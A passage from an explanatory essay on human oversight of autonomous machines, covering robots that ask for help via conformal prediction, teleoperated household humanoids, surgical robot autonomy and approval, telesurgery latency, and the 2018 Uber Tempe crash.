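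Suppose the three largest of the 19 scores are 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88. The 18th smallest is 0.70, so in a new situation the set of plausible actions contains every action with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains more than one, the robot lists them and asks the person to choose. If the set is empty, the robot also asks for help.

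Ren and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to heat food when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. The confidence values below are invented.

| Situation | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Each other option | Plausible set | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.36 | Below 0.10 | Both bowls | Asks which one |
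| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.92 | 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Plastic bowl | Acts correctly |
| Same instruction, poor view of the counter | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | Empty | Asks |
| Same instruction, metal bowl painted to look like plastic | 0.04 | 0.93 | Below 0.10 | Metal bowl | Acts wrongly |

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ordered from lowest to highest. The set leaves out the right action only if the new score is above the cutoff, meaning it ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets and more questions.

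The 10% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so a single set can give a worse result. With 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the robot's true success rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the cutoff so that the target would hold with 99% probability for their particular set. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

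Nineteen cases also can't support an error target much stricter than 10%. At 5% the cutoff is the largest score, and below 5% the formula requires a 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to ask for help every time. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases, and a target of one error in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. Collecting enough cases is practical for parcels and bowls, but it becomes a serious obstacle where errors are dangerous and realistic cases are scarce.

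### What the experiments found

In one of the 2023 experiments, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. The target was 75% success. KnowNo completed 74% of 50 trials, while the same planner without help completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options to the set until their total confidence passes a fixed level, reached about the same success rate but asked on 72% of steps.

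These rates are much worse than one call in 66 picks, but the researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so the comparison between methods matters more than the rates themselves.

A second experiment put a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%, but it completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the gripper can carry it out. The researchers also tested the system without the physical robot, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The system still chose correctly in 87% of cases, but it had to ask for help in 86% of all cases.

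Later researchers have extended the idea. *LBAP* (2024) uses KnowNo as a baseline and adds a check on whether each action is feasible. *INSIGHT* (2025) is about when to call for help in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), the plausible set consists of regions in the camera image. If the target is unambiguous, one version of that robot grasps an object or clears it out of the way. Otherwise, it asks for help. *CPNav* (2026) uses the same kind of set to choose movements while a robot searches an unfamiliar place for an object.

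### Confident mistakes

The argument about ranks fails if new situations differ from the calibration cases, as they certainly will in a warehouse. Plus One Robotics says that parcels get bigger and change colour before the year-end holidays, and that its robots have encountered burst packaging and long strips of paper tangled with parcels. A cutoff calibrated in June may be much too lenient in December, and the method itself would not reveal this.

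A robot that is confidently wrong does not ask for help, as with the painted bowl in the table. This can happen even while the guarantee holds, because the guarantee allows a 10% error rate. In some of these errors the robot does ask, and the person can see that the right action is missing from the list and stop the robot. In the others, the list contains only one action, which is wrong, and the robot takes it without asking.

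One remedy is to send people a random sample of the confident decisions as well. At 25 picks a minute, sampling one pick in 200 gives them seven or eight pictures an hour to check. The robot doesn't have to wait for these checks, so they cost wages but don't slow it down. If the error rate in the sample rises, the system needs new calibration cases.

A robot's confidence is also a poor guide when the fault is mechanical. A worn suction cup can make grasps fail repeatedly even though the software chose each one well. A crew chief may recognise the pattern quickly. A count of recent failures would also reveal it, so the system can switch control based on measured performance instead of the robot's confidence.

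The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation leaves out false interventions. A crew chief who chooses from a photograph in six seconds will sometimes choose badly. In a warehouse, the result is usually another failed pick.

### Turning corrections into training data

Corrections pay off beyond the single decision only if the robot learns from them.

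In *imitation learning*, a robot learns by copying recorded demonstrations. These mostly show people doing the task well, so a robot that drifts slightly off course may reach a situation that no demonstration covers, and its errors grow. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, a 2011 method called DAgger in which an expert gives the right action in situations the robot has reached by itself. In practice, a person often takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the recording of the correction becomes training data.

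Corrections are valuable because they come from the situations in which the robot fails. More recordings of a robot working alone may add much less. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that such data often bring modest gains that level off, and can make performance worse.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tests a system that separates questions from requests for a correction. A robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins, using a controller that had learned from 100 demonstrations. For each attempt, the controller proposes ten movements, a second model predicts how each would turn out, and a vision-language model compares the predicted results with the instruction. Conformal prediction then produces a set of plausible options, which can include "none of the above". If the set contains a single movement, the robot acts. If it contains several options, the instruction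 is ambiguous and the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot can't do the task yet and a person steers the arm through it.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 cases with a target of 85%. The vision-language model was badly overconfident when they just asked it to choose. It did better when they first had it list what the user might mean, such as left or right for "my dominant-hand side".

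In 40 test trials with the cup, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. However, the measure counts a spoken question as one step, so it probably understates the burden of asking.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a small add-on to the controller with the corrections and recalibrated the system. Their reported rates correspond to these numbers of trials:

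| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 30 | 34 |
| Called for a needed correction | 6 | 0 |
| Called for help needlessly | 1 | 0 |
| Acted and failed | 3 | 6 |

The 34 successes match the 85% target, and the robot no longer needed anyone to steer it. But the number of failures in which it went ahead without help doubled, though the difference is only three trials and could be chance. Anyone who judged the robot only by how seldom it called for help would have missed this increase. On a harder task, inserting a peg into a hole, success fell short of the target. The guarantee depends on accurate predictions of how each movement will turn out, and contact between a peg and a hole is hard to predict.

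Nieves doubts that interventions can get much shorter than six seconds, so a crew chief can take on more robots only if each one calls less often. This gives warehouses a strong reason to have robots learn from corrections. His company doesn't feed every intervention back into the software, though. A robot that learned from being guided through the spilled contents of a burst box, for example, might start to put loose items on a conveyor built for whole parcels. Nieves also expects new packaging to keep prompting some calls indefinitely. He sells remote supervision and so benefits if calls continue, but parcel carriers probably can't stop their customers from changing their boxes.

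Some robot makers now plan for a human operator from the start. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says its factory humanoid AIR starts every job under human control and learns to do it alone, "typically within a month". The operator then stays available for unfamiliar cases. The company was still testing the robot with manufacturers when it made this claim.

### Remote operators in the home

Household humanoids depend on people far more than parcel robots do. The best known is NEO, which the American company 1X opened for pre-order in October 2025 at $20,000 or $499 a month. In autumn 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders and promised the first US deliveries that year, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

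1X says on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default", as quoted by The NESS (2025), a sceptics' blog. But the founder, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first, according to the Jerusalem Post. For a chore that NEO hasn't learned, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who takes control of the robot in what the company calls Expert Mode.

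SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account from autumn 2026, describes a session in which an operator in the United States controls a household robot through a virtual-reality headset. Two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head show the home from about an adult's eye level, and the robot copies the operator's movements. The operator can also hear the room, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes. The owner has to approve the connection by voice or phone, and lights at the robot's ears change colour while somebody is connected.

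This is teleoperation, and the owner decides when it happens, so NEO can get help with an unfamiliar chore without having to detect its own limits. It still has to detect them during the chores it attempts alone.

Operating limits reduce the harm a robot can do. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO must not handle hot, sharp or very heavy things, and that cooking is blocked at first. A pause seldom matters, since chores such as laundry are not urgent. However, standing still is a less reliable fallback for a robot on two legs than for an arm bolted to the floor. In an early press trial, NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

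An operator was controlling it at the time. In the same trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment. Part of the slowness may come from latency. *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020) describes an experiment in which people steered a robot arm by moving their own arm to tidy away toy blocks, stir in a cake pan and trace letters. The robot arm was either slowed down or made to start each movement 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds late. People quickly adapted to the slower arm, but not to the delayed starts. They could also see the arm directly, whereas a 1X operator depends on cameras. If the operators stay in the United States when NEO reaches other countries, which 1X plans for 2027, distance will add to the delay. A signal takes about 45 milliseconds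 each way through 9,000 kilometres of optical fibre, not counting video processing.

The operator's wages matter more than the delay here. If an operator costs $25 an hour, which is a guess, the $499 monthly subscription covers 20 hours of work, or 40 minutes a day. At two minutes a garment, that is 20 garments a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. Expert Mode can hardly pay for itself as a laundry service. It makes sense for 1X mainly as a way to collect training data from real homes, and Børnich has said the company can't improve the product without its customers' data.

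Those data also make the arrangement intrusive. A crew chief who looks at a pile of parcels learns almost nothing about anyone, but a 1X operator may see medicines, letters and children. The loss of privacy starts as soon as the operator connects, and it depends more on what is in view than on how long the session lasts. It also affects guests and family members who never agreed to it.

1X promises to blur people in the camera image and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania notes that blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table. It also says that NEO won't enter a forbidden room at all, so it can't clean a bathroom the owner has marked off limits. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the ban as applying only under remote control. That would be a better design, because the robot could still clean the room on its own once it had learned how. Sharing data for training is optional, according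 to SMARTmania. None of these measures would help much against an intruder who broke into the system and took control of the robot's camera and arms. Børnich concedes that some risk of a security breach will always remain.

NEO's rivals face the same choice. BGR reports that the Chinese maker Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation. Figure, a Californian company, claims that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, on chores such as making beds and folding towels. A similar model without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. If the company's figures are right, that is rapid progress, but a robot that fails at 44% of its chores still needs somebody to finish them. Better hands alone won't remove that need, as Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* about NEO, whose hands can sense touch and control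 their force.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish ambiguous instructions from tasks beyond the robot's ability, and making this distinction could reduce the loss of privacy. If an instruction leaves unclear which cupboard the cups belong in, the robot can ask the people who live there. They know better than an operator would, and no stranger has to look inside the house. Someone else needs to take control only when the robot can't physically manage a chore, and the owner can do that too, since 1X lets owners steer NEO with a headset.

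## Surgical robots

Most surgical robots are teleoperated, like 1X's household humanoid during an Expert Mode session. A surgeon, usually a few metres from the patient, controls the robot, which copies the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale. Since the surgeon decides every movement, little is left to supervise.

When a surgical robot carries out part of an operation by itself, the case for a supervisor can change several times during the operation. The robot may move a gripper into place, a step it can repeat if it misses, and a minute later cut a duct, which nobody can undo. If an artery starts to bleed, there may be no time to ask anyone.

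### Levels of surgical autonomy

The usual scale comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues, who set out six levels in *Medical robotics* (2017).

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Decides and controls everything |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies or restricts movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses and starts the task |
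| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries out the chosen one | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans, acts and adapts the plan | Supervises and can step in |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Level 3 combines approval of the plan with a veto over its execution. At level 4 only the veto remains.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar scale to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It places 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three at level 3 mill bone for joint implants, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. With all seven robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the automated actions and decides which go ahead.

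*Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, still describes most robotic surgery as remote manipulation under the surgeon's full control. In July 2026, the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* reported that humanoid robots had removed a pig's gallbladder under surgeons' remote control.

A robot's level alone is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3, although both describe a robot that cuts to a plan while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues also point out that risk depends on the procedure. The hair robot ranks as high as the bone robot, but its typical mistake presumably destroys only a few follicles.

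### STAR and the pig's intestine

Bone is rigid, so a robot can match it to a scan and rely on its shape. Intestine stretches and slides, which makes sewing it much harder to automate. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was built to join two cut ends of intestine, a procedure called anastomosis, in which a badly placed stitch can cause a leak.

IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported in 2016 that an early version of the robot made stitches that were more even and resisted leaks better than those of experienced surgeons, but that researchers intervened with some form of guidance in about 40% of trials.

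In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved the work to keyhole surgery. The robot generated several stitching plans, the operator selected one, and the robot sewed by itself. On artificial bowel, it placed stitches more consistently than surgeons working by hand or with a da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. The team then operated on four live pigs and observed them for a week. According to *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, the joins held and the wounds healed no differently.

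*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in the living animals. That percentage fits 57 of 86 stitches, which would leave 29 that needed correcting. We can't compare it with the 40% from 2016 to measure progress, because it isn't a rate of human intervention. But a robot that misplaces about one stitch in three needs someone or something to check its work. It could still finish the job because a misplaced needle can usually be taken out and reinserted.

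### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

STAR relied on a special endoscope and on markers that glow in near-infrared light. SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, runs on an ordinary da Vinci robot and learned from recordings of people operating. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, in which the robot has to close a duct and an artery with clips and then cut each one between the clips.

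The system has two models. Every three seconds, a planner processes the last five endoscope images and generates an instruction in ordinary language, such as "grab gallbladder". A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner flags a problem, it sends a correction instead, for example to move the right arm further to the right.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the training data came from around 17 hours of recordings on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. In some recordings, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. These demonstrations of recovery serve the same purpose as the corrections that household and warehouse robots learn from.

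SRT-H then completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. No person corrected it, and it corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. In one case the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube. People still reloaded the clips and changed the tools while the robot paused.

The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, but the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. That was good enough because a wrong correction usually wastes only a few seconds before the planner looks again. A robot that couldn't recover from mistakes would complete all 17 steps only 84% of the time, even if it got each step right 99% of the time.

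In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had altered the instruments not to clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured speed and movement but did not test whether the clips would have held.

Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. The tissue didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The robot coped when the researchers dyed some of the tissue red to imitate blood, but dye doesn't keep flowing from a cut vessel as blood would.

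A surgeon can override SRT-H by voice or touchscreen, according to ZME Science. Because the second model already takes instructions in words, the surgeon can say "move the left gripper closer to me" without taking over the controls. The researchers want the robot to learn from such interventions, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). Nobody needed to intervene in the eight tests, however, so the results show how well the robot corrects itself but leave a surgeon's spoken corrections untested. Speaking a correction also takes a second or two, which is fast enough to fix a misplaced gripper but much too slow if an artery is spurting blood.

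### Results in living animals

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in living animals so far, described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded appendix removals on four live rabbits, mostly rehearsals without electric current. They trained a two-armed robot on 849 of these recordings, then had it operate on four other live rabbits, using a current to cut. The robot completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, software that enforces the arm's joint limits stopped it at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

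The robot chose its own movements five times a second, but the surgeon entered the phase of the operation by keypress: approaching the appendix, lifting it, bringing in the cutting instrument or cutting. The team's software for recognising the phase from the endoscope picture matched the surgeon's input at only 24.6% of control steps in the live rabbits. In earlier simulations, the robot reached the point of closing its jaws on the tissue in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in 25% when the phase came from a predictor trained on video of the demonstrations.

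So a few key presses were probably very valuable, while human help with the movements in between might have made things worse. Each instrument pivots where it passes through the abdominal wall, and sideways force there can injure the animal. When the robot was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of that point. The limit was 5 millimetres, and every breach that day happened while a person was steering.

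The researchers handled the current differently from the movements. It could flow only if, among other conditions, the robot requested it twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, and an operator had enabled it. In the three completed operations, it flowed for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds. A surgeon who took 1.5 seconds to react to a wrong burn would stop it a third to half of the way through, after it had damaged tissue, so a person has to approve the burn before it starts.

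Four animals on one day are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Another small study had a similar result on movement, though. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) compared a person with an automatic routine at guiding a thin tube into the pancreatic duct of two live pigs. Over 11 runs each, the routine averaged 223 seconds and the person 253. The person also moved the steering magnet more erratically.

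### Approval before a cut

The calculation from the first section shows why approval can be worth its cost at one step and not at another. The figures below are invented. Operating-room time costs $36 a minute, an approval takes ten seconds, and the surgeon catches 80% of errors. The surgeon also refuses 2% of correct actions, and each wrongful refusal wastes a minute. There is no extra labour cost because the surgeon is in the room anyway.

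| | Moving a gripper | Cutting a duct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot is wrong | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loss from an uncorrected error | $10 | $100,000 |
| Average saving from approval | $0.40 | $80.00 |
| Cost of the wait | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Cost of needless refusals | $0.68 | $0.72 |
| Net value of approval | −$6.28 | $73.28 |

Human approval is worthwhile only before the robot cuts the duct, even though the robot makes far more mistakes with the gripper. Waiting for approval does little harm, and neither does a needless refusal, because the robot can hold still and the duct will be in the same place ten seconds later.

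With these figures, human approval of each cut is worth the delay until the robot makes fewer than about one error in 12,000 cuts. To show with 95% confidence that a robot is this reliable, researchers would need about 36,000 cuts without an error. At two cuts per gallbladder, that is 18,000 gallbladders, whereas SRT-H has operated on eight.

The weakest assumption is that the surgeon catches 80% of the errors. Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003) and attributed 97% of them to a misperception of the anatomy. A robot that learned from surgeons' recordings could misread the anatomy in the same way as the surgeon, who would then approve the wrong cut. Even if the surgeon caught only 20% of errors, supervision would still save $20 per cut, about three times its cost.

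When a vessel is bleeding, the balance shifts against waiting for a surgeon's approval, because every second of delay adds to the harm. If a robot could reliably clamp the vessel, it should do so at once and let the surgeon judge the result afterward. Until robots can do this, a surgeon has to be close enough to take the instruments.

### Radiotherapy that follows breathing

Even in a routine operation, some tissue moves while a robot waits for its supervisor to respond. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* expects autonomy to come late to chest surgery, partly because breathing keeps the organs moving. In radiotherapy, machines already compensate for the same movement.

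A radiotherapy machine can deliver a planned dose to a target inside the skull while the clinician watches, because the skull holds the target still. But a tumour low in the lung may move two centimetres with each breath. If the tumour is a sphere three centimetres across, a fixed beam that covers its whole path has to irradiate twice the tumour's volume, and the extra volume is healthy lung.

A tracking system keeps the beam on the tumour instead. In one widely used design, a robot arm carries the radiation source. X-rays taken at intervals show where the tumour is, often with the help of small implanted gold markers, while a camera continuously follows lights on the patient's chest. Software models how the tumour moves with the chest to estimate the tumour's position between X-rays. Because the arm takes about a tenth of a second to respond, the software also predicts where the tumour will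 be by then.

Suppose a breath takes four seconds and the tumour moves smoothly back and forth over the two centimetres. Without prediction, a lag of 0.115 seconds would put the beam up to 1.8 millimetres off target. If a person had to approve each adjustment and took 1.5 seconds, the beam could be more than 18 millimetres off, which would make the treatment worse than using a fixed beam.

The clinician therefore approves the plan before the beam is turned on. The approval covers the outline of the tumour, the dose, the maximum dose to nearby organs, and how far the tumour's predicted position may differ from its position on the next X-ray before the machine pauses. Checking is worth most at this stage because a mistake in the plan affects every minute of treatment and often every session.

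During treatment, staff watch the patient and can switch off the beam if the patient coughs or shifts on the couch. They react too slowly to aim the beam, but they can usually stop it in time because the dose builds up gradually, and a delay of 1.5 seconds is less than a thousandth of a half-hour treatment. Switching off is also safe because staff can resume later, so a needless stop delays treatment by a few minutes at most.

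### Telesurgery and delay

In telesurgery, the surgeon steers the robot from another building or another continent, and the distance adds a delay that the surgery would otherwise not have. The delay that matters is the round trip, from the surgeon's hand movement to its effect appearing on the screen.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of delay on 16 medical students in *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014). The students cut tissue and drove needles on a simulator with delays of up to a second. Delays of up to 200 milliseconds had a mild effect. The researchers considered 300 milliseconds suitable as well, and 400 to 500 perhaps acceptable but tiring. They would allow 600 to 700 only for simple, low-risk operations, and found surgery very difficult above that. Experienced surgeons might do better, but mistakes on a simulator don't harm a patient, so these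 limits are probably not too strict.

The delay makes surgeons slow down. In the recordings from live rabbits, Yee and colleagues found that instruments moved at up to 110 millimetres a second, excluding the fastest 1%. At that speed, with a delay of 155 milliseconds, the instrument travels 17 millimetres before the surgeon sees it move.

In the first transatlantic operation, in 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with an average delay of 155 milliseconds. In 2024 a surgeon in Rome operated on the prostate of a patient in Beijing with a delay of about 135 milliseconds, and in 2025 a surgeon in Florida did the same for a patient in Angola, 11,000 kilometres away. A signal needs at least 110 milliseconds to travel that distance and back through optical fibre, so better equipment can't shorten the delay much.

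Single operations by famous surgeons are weak evidence of safety. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It randomly assigned 72 patients in China to remote or local operations on the kidney or prostate, and the remote operations were no less reliable. However, the distances were shorter and within one country, and 72 patients are too few to reveal a rare failure of the connection.

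Experiments can also understate the harm of delay. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight pairs of surgeons worked on pigs with delays of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, always in that order. The trainees at the controls had never performed robotic surgery, so they presumably got better with practice as the delay grew, which would hide some of its effect.

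A lost connection is more dangerous than a steady delay, so a surgical team stays with the patient and can take over. Greater autonomy might also help, because a distant surgeon who approves a cut and lets the robot make it could tolerate a one-second delay as long as the tissue stayed still.

### Can a surgeon who only watches still take over?

Approval and takeover both depend on the surgeon being attentive and well practiced. If Bainbridge's argument about automation holds for surgery, surgeons will find it harder to stay that way as robots improve.

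No surgeon has yet spent years mostly watching a robot operate on soft tissue, so the evidence on deskilling comes from related work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using software that points out growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. The study was observational, and changes in the patients or workload may have contributed to the drop, but it is large for doctors who kept performing the procedure themselves.

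Trainees may have more to lose. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared open and robotic surgery in teaching hospitals and found that trainees got much less practice in robotic operations, because the surgeon at the console needed little help. Watching even an expert was a poor way to learn, and many trainees qualified without becoming competent on the robot.

Some skills, however, last well. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' handling skills had mostly survived years of relying on automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments.

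Surgeons can also stay attentive more easily than other people who monitor machines, such as drivers of partly automated cars, whose attention drifts on long drives. In the rabbit operations, the robot worked for only 15 to 34 seconds at a time and the surgeon had to mark each phase, so there was little chance of boredom. Inattention is a greater concern when a robot mills bone for many minutes while the surgeon watches.

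If surgeons resemble pilots, they will keep their manual skill longer than their judgement, which they need to approve a cut. Doing some operations by hand every month would help them keep both. The robot could also hide its choice until the surgeon has marked the duct on the screen, and proceed only if the two choices match. Marking the duct would take a few seconds longer than pressing "approve", but the surgeon would have to look at the screen to do it.

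## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

The driver of a partly automated car may have to supervise it for hours at a time. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. This is supervision by veto, and the driver often gets no prompt to intervene, because a car can't warn of a hazard it has failed to recognise.

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 and puts partly automated cars at Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operating limits.

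### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to correct the system's mistakes, so in practice she had the job of a Level 2 driver.

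The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; software labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
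| 5.2 | Laser scanner registers an unknown object, assumed to be still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Relabels her a vehicle, assumed to be still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabels her a bicycle, soon predicted to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
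| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second hold on braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and on what objects of that type usually do. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object that was standing still or about to move along the next lane. The software also didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although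 Uber's test drivers had encountered some.

Uber's engineers built in the hold on braking deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up very abruptly, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no signal that it was waiting. After that second, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

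In Tempe, the hold took up 1 of the 1.2 seconds that remained. An operator who relied on the alert had 0.2 seconds left, which is too short for anyone to react.

An operator who watched the road would have had longer. The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was still in a bend. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from her, and the agency calculates that it would have stopped in time if the driver had started full braking within the next 1.9 seconds. That limit is probably too strict, because the agency appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed for braking from the time the car would have taken to reach her at full speed, and a braking car covers less ground. Based on the distance, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

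Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Yet 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds when the system warned her that it was disengaging. Uber's design depended on her noticing hazards without such a warning.

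Uber had also removed two safeguards. Until about five months earlier, each car had carried a second employee, who took notes and could remind the first to pay attention. The company also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its factory braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the situation on a track with a dummy and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on, which it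 could have done earlier.

### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. According to ABC15, a local television station, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

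*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

Her clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted sensibly on the information available in the control room.

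The idea fits Tempe less well. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear view, and she would probably have prevented the death if she had been watching. But she had no control over the number of people in the car, the one-second hold or the decision to switch off Volvo's braking. Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. A company that gives many people a tedious task should expect some of them to stop paying attention, even if those who do are at fault.

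Blame can also distort the decision to use a supervisor. A supervisor who catches few errors adds little to the net-value sum, but may still be very valuable to a company if courts and newspapers hold them responsible for whatever goes wrong. The company then has a reason to keep somebody at the wheel without spending much on helping them supervise well.

### Why attention fades

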